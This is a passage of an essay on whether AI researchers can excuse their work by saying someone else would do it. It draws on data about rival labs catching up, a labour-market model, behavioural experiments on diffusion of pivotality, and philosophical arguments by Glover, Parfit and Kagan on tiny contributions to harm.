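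So others did step in, but it took years, and they did not continue the star's work in the same way. The stars may even have been keeping others out. Azoulay and colleagues found that hardly any of the stars controlled grants or journals, and suggest that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. A leading researcher could then make less difference than it seems, or could mostly steer the field towards one approach.

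The study does not show that anyone did the work the dead scientists would have done. Azoulay and colleagues left the stars' own papers out of the counts, so a field could recover by this measure even if nobody made the discoveries its star would have made. They also advise against applying the results to fields that depend on large teams and expensive equipment, as frontier AI generally does.

### Joseph Redmon and YOLO

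In at least one well-known case, a leading AI researcher quit for moral reasons. Joseph Redmon created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a fast and widely used system for detecting objects in images. On 20 February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research because "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore". Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) reports that he was responding to a debate about whether AI researchers should have to describe the wider effects of their work when they submit a paper.

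The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* predicted that there would be no fourth version of YOLO, "at least not from Redmon directly". But Alexey Bochkovskiy, Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao released YOLOv4 on 23 April 2020, nine weeks after Redmon's tweet, and reported that it was about 10% more accurate and 12% faster than his third version. The company Ultralytics released YOLOv5 in June. The newsletter Import AI (2020), which covered the succession that month, wrongly dates Redmon's announcement to 2019, which makes the gap look much longer than it was.

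Nine weeks is too little time to notice a vacancy and develop a new system. Bochkovskiy had maintained his own version of Redmon's software for years, so YOLOv4 would probably have appeared around the same time if Redmon had stayed. When Redmon left, the field lost whatever else he would have produced, which might have been a rival fourth version or nothing.

By 2020 Redmon had also published the ideas and code that others needed to continue. A researcher may be much harder to replace before having an idea than after publishing it, and it is less clear who else would have invented YOLO. A rival detector called SSD, which also examines an image in a single pass, appeared six months after the first YOLO paper, but its developers knew of YOLO, so nobody can say how long they would have taken without it.

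### How quickly rivals catch up

The same question arises for whole companies. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about how the training worked. Other developers soon released similar models with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the trained network. The Chinese company Alibaba released QwQ in late November, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with an account of its training. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1, and answered 71.5% of a set of difficult science questions, compared with 75.7% for o1.

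Epoch AI tracks how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. Its main measure is an index that combines many benchmarks. The table lists Epoch's results alongside the two reproductions of o1.

| What the open models matched | Lag |
|---|---|
| Preview of o1, by QwQ | 11 weeks |
| Preview of o1, by R1 | 130 days |
| General capability, 2025 measurement | 3 months |
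| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capabilities, 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, 2026 | about 7 months |

The two figures for general capability correspond to gaps of about 7 and 8 index points, a widening that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as slight. The figures for cyber capabilities and furniture, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, suggest that the delay depends on the skill. A company might therefore be a few months ahead in general and considerably further ahead in a skill that matters for safety.

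The length of a delay also depends on what counts as catching up. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. But it scored 51 on the index he used, while the best closed model already scored 60. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, which compares results on public and private benchmarks.

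Two models with similar scores may also differ in how useful they are. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas newer open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay for. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if they are roughly right, the first useful substitute for o1 came much later than the first model to match its scores.

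None of these lags directly measures what would have happened without the leader. Followers know the goal is achievable, and can study the leader's model and sometimes train on its answers. Without that help, they might have needed much longer. But the most likely substitute for a leading closed company is another closed company, which may be only weeks behind.

The lags also measure the effect of whole companies rather than individual employees. Suppose AI would have reached some level four months later if a particular company had never existed. Divided equally among 1,000 researchers, that delay is about three hours each. An equal division is unrealistic, since a few people may account for weeks and others for almost nothing, and colleagues depend on one another. Still, it suggests that a typical employee's delay is far shorter than her company's lead.

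### What one refusal does to employment

Someone deciding whether to take a job can also use the labour market to estimate how replaceable they are. When one person refuses, the employer has to offer more pay to attract somebody else, or do without. How often each happens depends on two elasticities. When pay rises by 1%, the number of people willing to do the work rises by S% (the elasticity of supply), and the number employers want to hire falls by D% (the elasticity of demand).

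Suppose N people do this work, one of them withdraws, and pay rises by a small fraction w. Then:

- change in the number of people willing to work = −1 + S × N × w
- change in the number of people employers want = −D × N × w

Pay stops rising when the two changes are equal, which happens when N × w = 1/(S + D). Putting this into the second line gives the result:

fall in employment = D/(S + D)

If S is 1 and D is 0.5, each refusal reduces employment by 0.5/1.5, or one third of a job. For every three people who refuse, employers replace two and give up on one position. In a field of 1,000 people, each refusal raises pay by less than 0.07%, so nobody would notice the adjustment.

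For very scarce talent, higher pay attracts hardly anyone new, so S is close to zero. If S is 0.02 and D is still 0.5, a refusal reduces employment by 0.96 of a job, almost a whole position. But if employers also care little about how much they pay, with D at 0.02 as well, employment falls by only half a job, because they will pay almost anything to attract the few people who can be persuaded.

These values are illustrative because nobody has reliable estimates for frontier AI research. S also depends on the time horizon. Training a researcher takes years, so one person's refusal might remove most of a position this year but much less by 2031, once higher pay has drawn more students into the field. The formula also assumes that pay adjusts freely. If a company has decided to hire exactly ten people and has a queue of good applicants, the eleventh candidate replaces anyone who declines.

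The formula counts workers and ignores differences in their productivity. If the replacements in the first example are only 80% as productive, the lost work is 1 − 0.8 × 2/3, or 47% of what the person who refused would have done. And if the replacement comes from another AI company, that company now has a vacancy too, so the calculation has to cover the whole field rather than one employer. This estimate is purely factual and doesn't settle whether the philosopher William MacAskill is right to give replaceability moral weight when advising people on careers.

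### What companies will pay for one researcher

Pay gives some evidence of how scarce employers think a person's skills are. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed his account. That summer, The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $125 million over four years. When he declined, Meta roughly doubled the offer, and he accepted.

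A company would hardly pay $250 million for work it could get from the next candidate for $1 million, so the offers suggest that Meta saw no close substitute for a few people. Someone who accepts such an offer cannot easily claim that anyone could do the job, unless he thinks Meta overestimated how hard he would be to replace.

A highly paid person may still be replaceable, though. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing power, and the best candidate would make that computing power 2% more productive than the second-best would. Hiring the best one is then worth $200 million a year, even though the second-best could do nearly everything he does. In the formula at the start of this section, q is very close to 1 but h is enormous. The small part of the work that a substitute could not do may matter a great deal, for harm as well as profit.

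An employer may also gain far more from a hire than AI progress as a whole does. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta brings knowledge that helps Meta catch up, but leaves OpenAI with a vacancy. The huge offers also went to a small number of people, so they are little evidence about the thousands of engineers whose employers have many applicants who could fill their posts.

### AI as the substitute

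A researcher's substitute may be an AI system. AI systems now write most of the code in some labs, which has probably made anyone there whose job is mainly writing code to other people's specifications more replaceable. A company can run more copies of a coding model whenever it has the chips, so the supply of such work responds strongly to its price. This makes S large in the employment formula, which means that a refusal changes little.

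The answer is less clear for people who choose the experiments and judge the results. Suppose a researcher used to test one idea a month and now directs enough AI agents to test ten. Her choices now affect ten times as many experiments, so her absence matters more if she chooses ideas better than her colleagues do. It matters less if they choose just as well and have time to direct her agents too.

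When a researcher leaves a lab with a fixed number of chips, she frees the ones her experiments would have used. Her colleagues can then run the best experiments that had been waiting. The lab loses only the difference in value between her experiments and theirs, which may be small if good ideas are plentiful and chips are scarce.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) directly tested whether AI could substitute for human researchers in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It gave AI agents the code for one record and asked them to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. Agents built on R1 and o3-mini, which were leading models at the time, struggled to match the human speedups, even when given detailed descriptions of the exact changes to make.

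That result is from June 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so it doesn't show that today's agents would fail. The task was also easier than replacing a contestant, because a human had already found each improvement. But much of the speedrun's progress came from techniques imported directly from papers and software libraries, so an agent that could reliably find such techniques and make them work could replace many contestants without being very original.

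If labs automate this kind of work, "someone else would do it" will become true of more researchers, because software could do their work instead. That wouldn't mean the excuse is already true of the people building the automation. A refusal today may still remove part of a position or delay a result by some hours or weeks, but it might change almost nothing once the systems can do the job. A researcher who wants her refusal to make a difference therefore has a reason to refuse before then.

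## How the excuse changes what people do

People who believe that others would replace them may act on that belief even if it is false, and even if they think it excuses nothing. Andrew Fastow was chief financial officer of the energy company Enron from 1998 to 2001 and served a six-year prison sentence for his part in hiding its losses. He later said that if he had refused to go on, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". He said that using that excuse would be like defending a murder by saying someone else would have committed it.

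Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) quote this remark in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, taking it from a 2016 book by Eugene Soltes. Fastow made it after his conviction, so it is hard to tell whether the thought of a replacement had made it easier for him to go along. Testing this requires an experiment that makes some people replaceable and others not, while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

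### Eight people and eight mice

Falk and colleagues ran such an experiment with 252 people in Bonn, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 124 each decided alone whether to have one healthy young mouse gassed in exchange for €10. If they refused, they received nothing and the mouse lived. Participants had first watched a video of mice dying this way.

The other 128 people decided in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Each person still received €10 for agreeing and nothing for refusing, but if even one member agreed, all eight mice were killed. Members chose at the same time, without knowing what the others chose.

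Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% agreed to the killing, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. If being in a group made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about 4% of the time. The effect of being replaceable may be larger than this gap, because people in groups had to accept the deaths of eight mice instead of one.

Every group's mice died. A group could save its mice only if all eight members refused. Even if people in groups had refused as often as those who decided alone, each group would have had less than a 1% chance of saving its mice. Most of the extra deaths therefore came from this rule rather than from the change in people's behaviour.

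### How refusals unravel

Falk and colleagues explain the change in behaviour with a model of a consequentialist, someone who judges an act only by its outcome. Let the benefit of receiving €10 count as 1, and let c be the person's moral cost, which is how bad the mice's deaths seem to them on the same scale. Let p be the chance, in their view, that all seven others refuse, since only then is the person pivotal. The two choices are worth:

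- agree: 1 − c, because the person gets the money and the mice certainly die
- refuse: −(1 − p) × c, because the person gets no money and the mice die unless all the others refuse too

Agreeing is at least as good as refusing when 1 − c ≥ −(1 − p) × c, which simplifies to c ≤ 1/p. Here p is the person's chance of being pivotal, and c is how bad the death or deaths seem to them, in units of €10. A person who decides alone has a p of 1 and agrees only if the death seems no worse than losing €10. Someone in a group who sees a 25% chance of being pivotal agrees even if the deaths seem as bad as losing €40.

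Each person who agrees for this reason makes the others less likely to be pivotal, which gives them more reason to agree too. Falk and colleagues used participants' choices and beliefs to estimate how moral costs vary from person to person. The table shows what their estimates imply for a group whose members all start by assuming they are pivotal and then keep adjusting to what the others would do.

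| Step | Believed chance of being pivotal | Agree if the deaths seem no worse than losing | Share who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | €10 | 9% |
| 2 | 52% | €19 | 22% |
| 3 | 17% | €57 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.4% | about €2,600 | 86% |

The remaining 14% refuse whatever the others do. Falk and colleagues call them deontologists, because they follow a rule against killing instead of weighing outcomes. Nobody in the table cares less about the mice at later steps, but most of the people who agree at step 4 would have refused at step 1.

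The real participants came closest to step 3. In the model, this is because they overestimated their own influence. Since 58.6% agreed, the chance that seven other people would all refuse was about 0.2%, but a quarter of participants put it above 35%. Participants who thought they were more likely to be pivotal were also much less likely to agree.

The result was bad even by the participants' own standards. Falk and colleagues estimate that the average person minded the deaths about as much as losing €71, yet nobody gained more than €10. The average loss was equivalent to about €65. These figures depend on an assumption about how moral costs are distributed, but they show how people who each make a reasonable calculation can together produce an outcome most of them would have paid to avoid.

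Whether beliefs caused the choices is less certain. Someone who wants the money might persuade himself that the mice are doomed anyway. To check for this, Falk and colleagues asked 87 uninvolved people, whose predictions were about the same as the participants' own, to predict the choices in a later version of the experiment. Self-deception therefore probably played only a small part. But people who care little about mice may also assume that others care as little, and their indifference would then explain both their beliefs and their choices.

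### After someone else has done it

In that later version, 481 people could keep €10 or have €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation of €120. Many participants then played an unexpected second round, and those in groups first learned whether anyone had cancelled the donation. Selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups, but by less than one point among people deciding alone. The model predicts this, because people who had refused the money and seen the donation cancelled anyway had reason to think themselves less pivotal.

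In thirty more groups, members decided one at a time, knowing what earlier members had chosen. Once somebody had cancelled the donation, about 95% of those who followed took the money. Of the members who went first, 43.3% took it in the first round and 76.7% in the second.

An AI researcher may feel much the same when a rival has already released a similar system. But in the experiment, the first selfish choice caused all the harm, so the later ones added none. A second or third company that builds a dangerous system may add to the harm, for instance by making the system cheaper or pressuring the others to move faster. "It has already happened" is then a much weaker reason to join in.

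### Traders who can replace one another

AI companies compete for customers and staff, so their situation may be closer to a market than to a group decision. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) compared three experimental markets, each with five buyers and five sellers. Every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. The gain that a buyer and seller could share fell from €3.80 on the first trades to €0.20 on the last.

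In the first market, each person could trade only once, so each refusal reduced the number of possible trades. In the second, each person could trade three times, and a refusal still had an effect. In the third, a single buyer and a single seller could make all fifteen trades, so one person's refusal didn't prevent any trades.

In the third market, 83% of participants tried at least once to make the least profitable trades, which destroyed a €1.50 donation for a gain of €0.20, compared with 16% in the first market and 32% in the second. Even among the half of participants who had earlier valued the donations most, 72% tried to make these trades when others could fully replace them.

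The rules account for part of this gap. In the first market, anyone who had already traded could not trade again, so only one buyer and one seller were left to attempt the fifth trade. A fairer comparison is the share of possible trades that participants completed, which was 75.5% in the first market, 78.3% in the second and 99% in the third.

A few ruthless traders could also have produced the 99% by taking every trade that the others turned down. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by forming markets of people with middling moral views and telling participants that the others in their market had similar views. They traded about as much as people in the original third market, which suggests that ordinary people were willing to make the harmful trades once others could make them instead.

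To test the role of beliefs, Ziegler and colleagues gave some traders selected information from earlier sessions. Those who came to expect more activity from others traded more themselves. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters changed the beliefs. But hearing that many people trade can make trading seem normal and also make refusal seem futile, and the two effects are hard to separate. Participants' estimates of how many others would try to trade were also unrelated to their estimates of how likely it was that the next trade depended on them, so they may not have thought very precisely about replacement.

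*Morals in multi-unit markets* (2020), the working paper behind the article, also reports that after taking part in markets where people could trade more than once, participants were too pessimistic about one another's morals. They had watched others trade and apparently did not account for how many did so only because they thought refusing was pointless. Employees of an AI company could make the same mistake about colleagues who keep working despite private doubts.

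### Can a social norm hold people back?

People might trade more because they come to see trading as acceptable. To test this, Ziegler and colleagues asked participants to guess how most people in their session would rate cancelling a €1.50 donation in return for €1, and paid them for guessing correctly. The average guess was no better than "somewhat socially inappropriate" in any of the markets, and the differences between markets could have been due to chance. Participants in the third market traded almost as much as they could while believing that others disapproved. Fastow's view of his own conduct was similar, at least in hindsight.

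Bartling and Özdemir (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*. In their experiments, participants knew that if they turned down a profitable opportunity for ethical reasons, a competitor might take it. The paper's 2017 version reported that people did not use the replacement excuse when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more likely to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place.

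The published article makes a weaker claim, describing the data as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the effect of the excuse. The caution is sensible because an experiment that finds no effect may have had too few participants to detect a small one.

The two teams' results still conflict. In Ziegler and colleagues' third market, people recognised a norm against trading and ignored it. This may be because the norm was weak, since people tend to obey a rule against something shocking more than one against something "somewhat inappropriate". Refusing may also have felt especially futile because the traders had only 14 seconds for each decision and could see the trades going ahead without them.

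The teams also asked different questions. Bartling and Özdemir compared how people behave with and without a norm. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, the norm was about equally strong in every market, so their results show that it could fail, but not how people would have behaved without it. The mouse experiment is of limited help here because Falk and colleagues did not measure the norm, though most people presumably disapprove of killing a healthy animal for €10, and more people did it in groups.

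A rule in a laboratory's code of conduct might restrain researchers who think they are replaceable, but relying on disapproval alone would be unwise. Public commitments by many workers at once could do more, because they also make replacement less likely.

### When the excuse is only a sentence

The experiments so far varied whether people really could replace one another. In everyday life, people often just hear the excuse, from a colleague or in their own heads, while the facts stay the same. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) tested the effect of hearing it on 2,369 people in Germany.

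Participants chose between a flight and a train journey, between an ordinary and an organic cotton T-shirt, and between apples from New Zealand and apples from Germany. Choosing the cheaper, more polluting option could earn them the price difference, such as €25 for the flight, while choosing the cleaner option could lead to a donation that reduced carbon emissions. The experimenters randomly selected 20% of participants and carried out one choice for each of them, so everyone had a reason to choose honestly.

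One group of participants saw only the options. A second group also read neutral information, such as that seats were still available and that other people faced the same choice. A third group read this information and then the replacement excuse, "if you don't take the flight, someone else might take it instead". A fourth group read the information and then a different excuse, that a seat might stay empty if they didn't fly.

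In the preliminary results, the replacement excuse raised the share who chose the flight by 5.5 percentage points compared with people who saw only the options. It raised the share who chose the ordinary T-shirt by 5.4 points, though the evidence for this is weaker, and had no clear effect on the choice of apples. The excuse about waste had larger effects on the same three choices, of 12.1, 11.5 and 7.9 points.

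The finished version, Holzmann's *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (2026), weakens the case for the replacement excuse. It reports that only the excuse about waste had a significantly larger effect than the neutral information alone; the replacement excuse did not. People who read that others face the same choice may think of the replacement excuse themselves, so stating it would add little. Stating it may also have a small additional effect that this experiment could not distinguish from chance.

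Both excuses made participants think that selfish choices were more common and switch to the polluting option for a smaller saving. The preliminary figures show that people were already too pessimistic, guessing on average that 53% of participants would choose the flight when only 35% did. Holzmann corrected such mistakes in a follow-up one to two weeks later, but this did not weaken the effect of the waste excuse on people's choices. A researcher who has grown comfortable with an excuse may likewise keep acting on it after learning that others are more scrupulous than she thought.

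Here, the excuse itself seems to shift people's beliefs in a convenient direction, whereas in Falk and colleagues' model people calculate what follows from their beliefs about others, so better information should change what they do. Evidence about how replaceable AI researchers really are should influence them if they are calculating, but it may make little difference if they are rationalising.

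Holzmann also ran a separate experiment in which replacement was real. A first buyer could buy up to two products, each of which caused carbon emissions, and in some markets a second buyer could take whatever the first one left. Total purchases rose when there was a second buyer, mainly because second buyers took what was left rather than because first buyers bought more in the expectation of being replaced. Many first buyers evidently held back even though someone else could step in. This conflicts with the results of the mouse experiment and of Ziegler and colleagues' third market, perhaps because a buyer who took everything would also have left nothing for the other person.

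The possibility of replacement also reduced support for a carbon price by about five percentage points, but only when the money went to the state budget. This drop is the opposite of what one might expect from people who can do little by refusing on their own, since a carbon price binds everyone. Holzmann suggests that some people thought it unfair to price the second buyer out of the market.

### What AI developers say

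None of these experiments studied AI researchers. Falk and colleagues recruited mainly undergraduates, Ziegler and colleagues used university participant pools with an average age of 21, and Danzer and Holzmann surveyed the German public. The participants made quick decisions about small sums, and read in the instructions exactly what harm would follow. AI researchers are choosing careers, may earn very high salaries, and often believe their work will do more good than harm. The experiments show that being replaceable can change what people do, but they don't measure how large this effect is among AI researchers.

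Researchers may misjudge how replaceable they are in either direction. Participants in Falk and colleagues' study thought they were pivotal far more often than they were, while the structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed greatly overestimated how often a rival would beat them to publication. If AI researchers are more like the biologists, they will accept the excuse more often than the facts justify.

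Interviews provide evidence closer to AI, although they rely on what people say about themselves. For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), David Gray Widder and colleagues interviewed contributors to an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. The contributors' views of their responsibilities centered on the ideas that technology is neutral, that its development is inevitable, and that anyone should be free to use open-source code for any purpose. The belief in inevitability goes further than the replacement excuse, because it implies that nothing would change even if many volunteers left at once. Widder and colleagues argue that openness helps people find harmful flaws in such software but does little to prevent its misuse.

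Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for a 2023 article on responsibility in the AI "supply chain", the series of people and companies whose software goes into a finished product. The engineers often did not think it was their job to answer the questions in ethical guidelines, and left them to whoever came before or after them in the chain. This resembles the replacement excuse, except that an engineer who relies on the customer to prevent misuse expects someone else to stop the harm rather than cause it.

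People may also carry on for reasons unrelated to whether someone else would replace them. In another 2023 study, Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, but insecure personal circumstances and their employers' incentives limited what the engineers could do about them. An engineer who stays quiet because she needs the job may be more comfortable saying that someone else would have done the work.

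Surveys of AI researchers have covered the risks they expect more than how they justify their own part. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Many researchers therefore take the danger seriously, but their reasons for staying in the field may differ. Some may work on making AI safer, others may expect the benefits to outweigh the risk, and others may think leaving would change nothing. A better way to test whether the excuse affects behavior would be to ask researchers how soon somebody would replace them if they left, give half of them evidence about the true figure, and see whether their plans changed.

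## Contributions that seem too small to matter

A researcher who says her part in AI progress is too small to matter usually means that her work leaves nobody noticeably worse off, so she does no wrong even if the field as a whole does harm. She is probably right that her contribution is small, since most people in AI account for a very small share of its progress. Her conclusion that she does no wrong is harder to defend. Philosophers have tested this kind of reasoning for fifty years on cases about food, pain, votes and chickens. According to Venkatesh's *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, much of the recent debate concerns whether an act's impact can be so small that it makes no expected difference to the outcome.

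### The bandits and the beans

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) set out the problem in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He thought most people would not take this defence very seriously in real cases, but that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to refute.

In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred baked beans. A week later the bandits return, and each takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go as hungry as they did the week before, but because one bean makes no noticeable difference, the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

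Glover answers with the principle of divisibility. If it takes a hundred acts like mine to cause a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of that harm, even though nobody could detect my part. Each bandit still eats a hundred beans, and spreading the loss over a hundred victims does not reduce it.

The principle covers only harms that come in degrees. Pomona College's course notes on the essay, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), highlight Glover's distinction between discrimination thresholds and absolute thresholds. Below a discrimination threshold, each act adds to the harm, but by too little for the victim to detect, as with the beans. Below an absolute threshold, there is no harm at all, as when a bridge stands until one lorry too many drives onto it.

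The harm an AI system does can grow with each improvement or depend only on whether the system passes a threshold. Suppose 3,000 engineers build a voice model, and fraudsters use it to steal $300 from each of a million people. If the fraudsters would have stolen slightly less with a slightly worse model, and the engineers contributed equally, each engineer's work cost each victim ten cents. A victim would hardly notice that loss, but over a million victims it comes to $100,000 per engineer. If the model only had to sound human enough to fool people, and it passed that threshold easily, a single engineer's improvements may have cost the victims nothing.

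The notes also list "size illusions", in which a contribution looks trivial only because the whole is large. Two weeks is about 0.1% of the forty years since Hinton and his colleagues published their paper on backpropagation, but it is still two weeks for everyone the technology affects. Glover discussed whether people who accept such arguments should keep them secret, because others would use bad versions of them to rationalise terrible behaviour. The experiments on the replacement excuse suggest that this concern was reasonable.

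### The Harmless Torturers

Derek Parfit developed Glover's idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a more disturbing example. A thousand torturers each have one victim, who is already in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and thinks each acts just as wrongly as he did under the old method.

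A torturer might reply that a pain nobody can notice is no pain. Parfit answers with two claims that both look plausible:

1. A person's pain cannot get worse unless that person could notice the difference.
2. If a pain is no worse at noon than at eleven, and no worse at eleven than at ten, it is no worse at noon than at ten.

The first claim implies that no single turn of the switch makes the pain worse. The second implies that a thousand turns therefore make it no worse than no turns at all. Since the victim is in agony, at least one claim must be false. Parfit rejects the first, because people make small mistakes about their own experiences and could mind a pain slightly more without realising it. Anyone who rejects the second claim must accept that many acts can together make a pain much worse even if none of them makes it worse alone. Both options rule out the defence that an act is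 harmless whenever nobody could notice its effect.

In 1984 Parfit preferred the explanation that each torturer acts wrongly because he knowingly belongs to a group that together inflicts great suffering. On this account, members must know what their acts do in combination and believe that enough others will act too. A researcher who expects AI to do serious harm and keeps advancing it for the salary meets this condition, but one who reasonably expects it to do more good than harm does not.

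Parfit later changed his mind about groups. In his rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) imagined a torturer's innocent nephew who visits on a holiday, when none of the torturers is at work, and presses the button once. Lightning has already half-primed the machines. Many people think the nephew does nothing wrong, since he belongs to no group. But the victims feel the same whether lightning or five hundred torturers primed the machines, and Parfit could not see how the difference could matter morally. He concluded that each act is wrong because of what it adds.

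The two accounts differ on an AI engineer whose project fails completely. Under the 1984 account, her membership in the group may still count against her. Under the 1988 account, she added nothing, though she may deserve blame for what she was trying to do.

Because people find it hard to take tiny, scattered effects seriously, the draft also suggests imagining the same total effect falling on one person. An engineer on the voice model could ask whether she would take $100,000 from a single pensioner. Parfit accepts that blame may differ between the two cases, since a soldier who kills civilians with a bayonet shows a worse character than one who bombs them from above the clouds. But he thinks the acts are equally bad if the civilians die in both cases.

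Dividing a harm equally works only if every contribution adds the same amount. In Parfit's counterexample, four people must stand on a platform to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. Any one of them could instead single-handedly save fifty other people. Each rescuer's equal share of the miners is 25 lives, which suggests that leaving to save fifty is better, but if one rescuer leaves, all hundred miners die. Equal shares fail in the same way for a dangerous AI project that needs all four of its specialists, because any one of them could stop it by leaving.

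### A small chance of a large effect

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, agrees that the torturers do wrong but finds it hard to believe in pain that nobody can feel, and argues that we don't have to. Suppose there is one victim, and a thousand people each control one switch. The victim says he is in no pain when every switch is off and in agony when every switch is on. If the switches are turned on one at a time, his answer must change at some point, so at least one switch must make a difference to how he feels.

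Kagan concedes that the change may be very slight. The victim might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. A critic could say that this is Parfit's imperceptible pain under another name, but the person who flips a switch has no excuse on either view. If the critic is right, the small effects are real and add up. If Kagan is right, some acts trigger a noticeable effect, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

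For triggers, Kagan uses expected value, which is the size of each possible effect multiplied by its probability. Suppose every Nth act triggers a harm N times as large as h, the average harm per act. Someone who doesn't know where the trigger lies should calculate:

expected harm of one act = (1/N) × (N × h) = h

His example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases don't trigger an order, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so the expected harm of a purchase is one chicken's suffering. If exactly 75 people buy a chicken that day, any one of them, regardless of their place in the queue, could have prevented the third order by staying away. If 67 people do, none of them could have prevented an order alone.

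The calculation applies well to AI development because companies release models at intervals. Suppose a lab releases a new model every 13 weeks, and an engineer finishes an improvement a week sooner than a colleague would have. Usually the improvement waits a week longer for the next release. But it has a 1 in 13 chance of being included in an earlier release and reaching the public 13 weeks sooner. On average, the improvement reaches the public one week sooner, the same as if the company released each improvement as soon as it was ready.

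Very small chances also matter when the stakes are high. Parfit points out that a one-in-a-million chance per day of a catastrophic failure sounds negligible for one component of a nuclear reactor. But there may be many reactors with many such components, running every day, so engineers who ignored every risk of that size would soon cause a disaster.

### What buffers do to the chance

Kagan allows one exception, for a shopper who somehow learns that exactly 66 other people will buy chicken that day, because buying the 67th would do no harm. Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this exception is closer to the normal case, because people usually know something about how far away the next threshold is.

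In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. His neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next one. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer should expect her purchase to cause about one extra shirt to be printed, which would require a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the extra 5,000. But she affects production only if exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt that month, which is extremely unlikely given his years of sales.

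If monthly sales followed a bell curve with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, her chance of being pivotal would be about 1 in 80 billion. That figure is right only if the sales record is a completely reliable guide to future sales. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance of something unusual, such as a celebrity wearing the shirt, after which sales could be anything from 10,000 to 30,000. Her chance of being pivotal rises to about 1 in 2 million, and her expected effect to 1/400 of a shirt. This is still far below one shirt, so Budolfson is right about Richard, but it is about 40,000 times the earlier estimate. Buffers give less reassurance when the future is less predictable than Richard's sales.

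Budolfson thinks real supply chains resemble Richard's basement. Shops throw some meat away or sell it for dog food, and this slack keeps one customer's choice from affecting a farm. He also notes the odd implication that, if waste makes a purchase harmless, farmers could make their customers' purchases permissible by raising and wasting even more animals. By the same reasoning, an AI company could make its employees' work permissible by hiring spare engineers.

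Richard Chappell replies in a blog post, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), that a buffer can absorb the effect of a group's actions as well as an individual's. If a thousand new customers bought Richard's shirts, sales would still fall short of 18,001. The thousand would have as little effect together as each has alone, so the theory gives the group and the individual the same advice. This answers the objection that people who each follow their reasons will together do badly, but only for groups too small to use up the buffer.

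Buffers also run out eventually, so if many acts in a series do no harm although the whole series does great harm, the remaining acts must do more harm than the average. A shopper who knows that 66 others will buy a chicken can buy one without doing harm, but a shopper who knows that 74 others will is about to cause the suffering of 25 chickens.

An AI researcher may know whether her work is holding up a model. If her lab's new data centre opens in September and her training method will be ready in June, finishing a week early probably changes nothing. If the chips are already idle until she fixes a fault, each day she saves brings the model a day closer. Many engineers could find out which case applies by asking a project manager, and the answer would tell them more about their own effect than their company's average would.

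### Helping without making a difference

Kagan and Budolfson disagree about probabilities, but both assume that an outcome gives someone a reason to act only if the act might change it. Julia Nefsky rejects this assumption. Chappell reports in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that she doubts expected value solves the problem when people have either an extremely small chance of changing the outcome or a chance of changing it very slightly.

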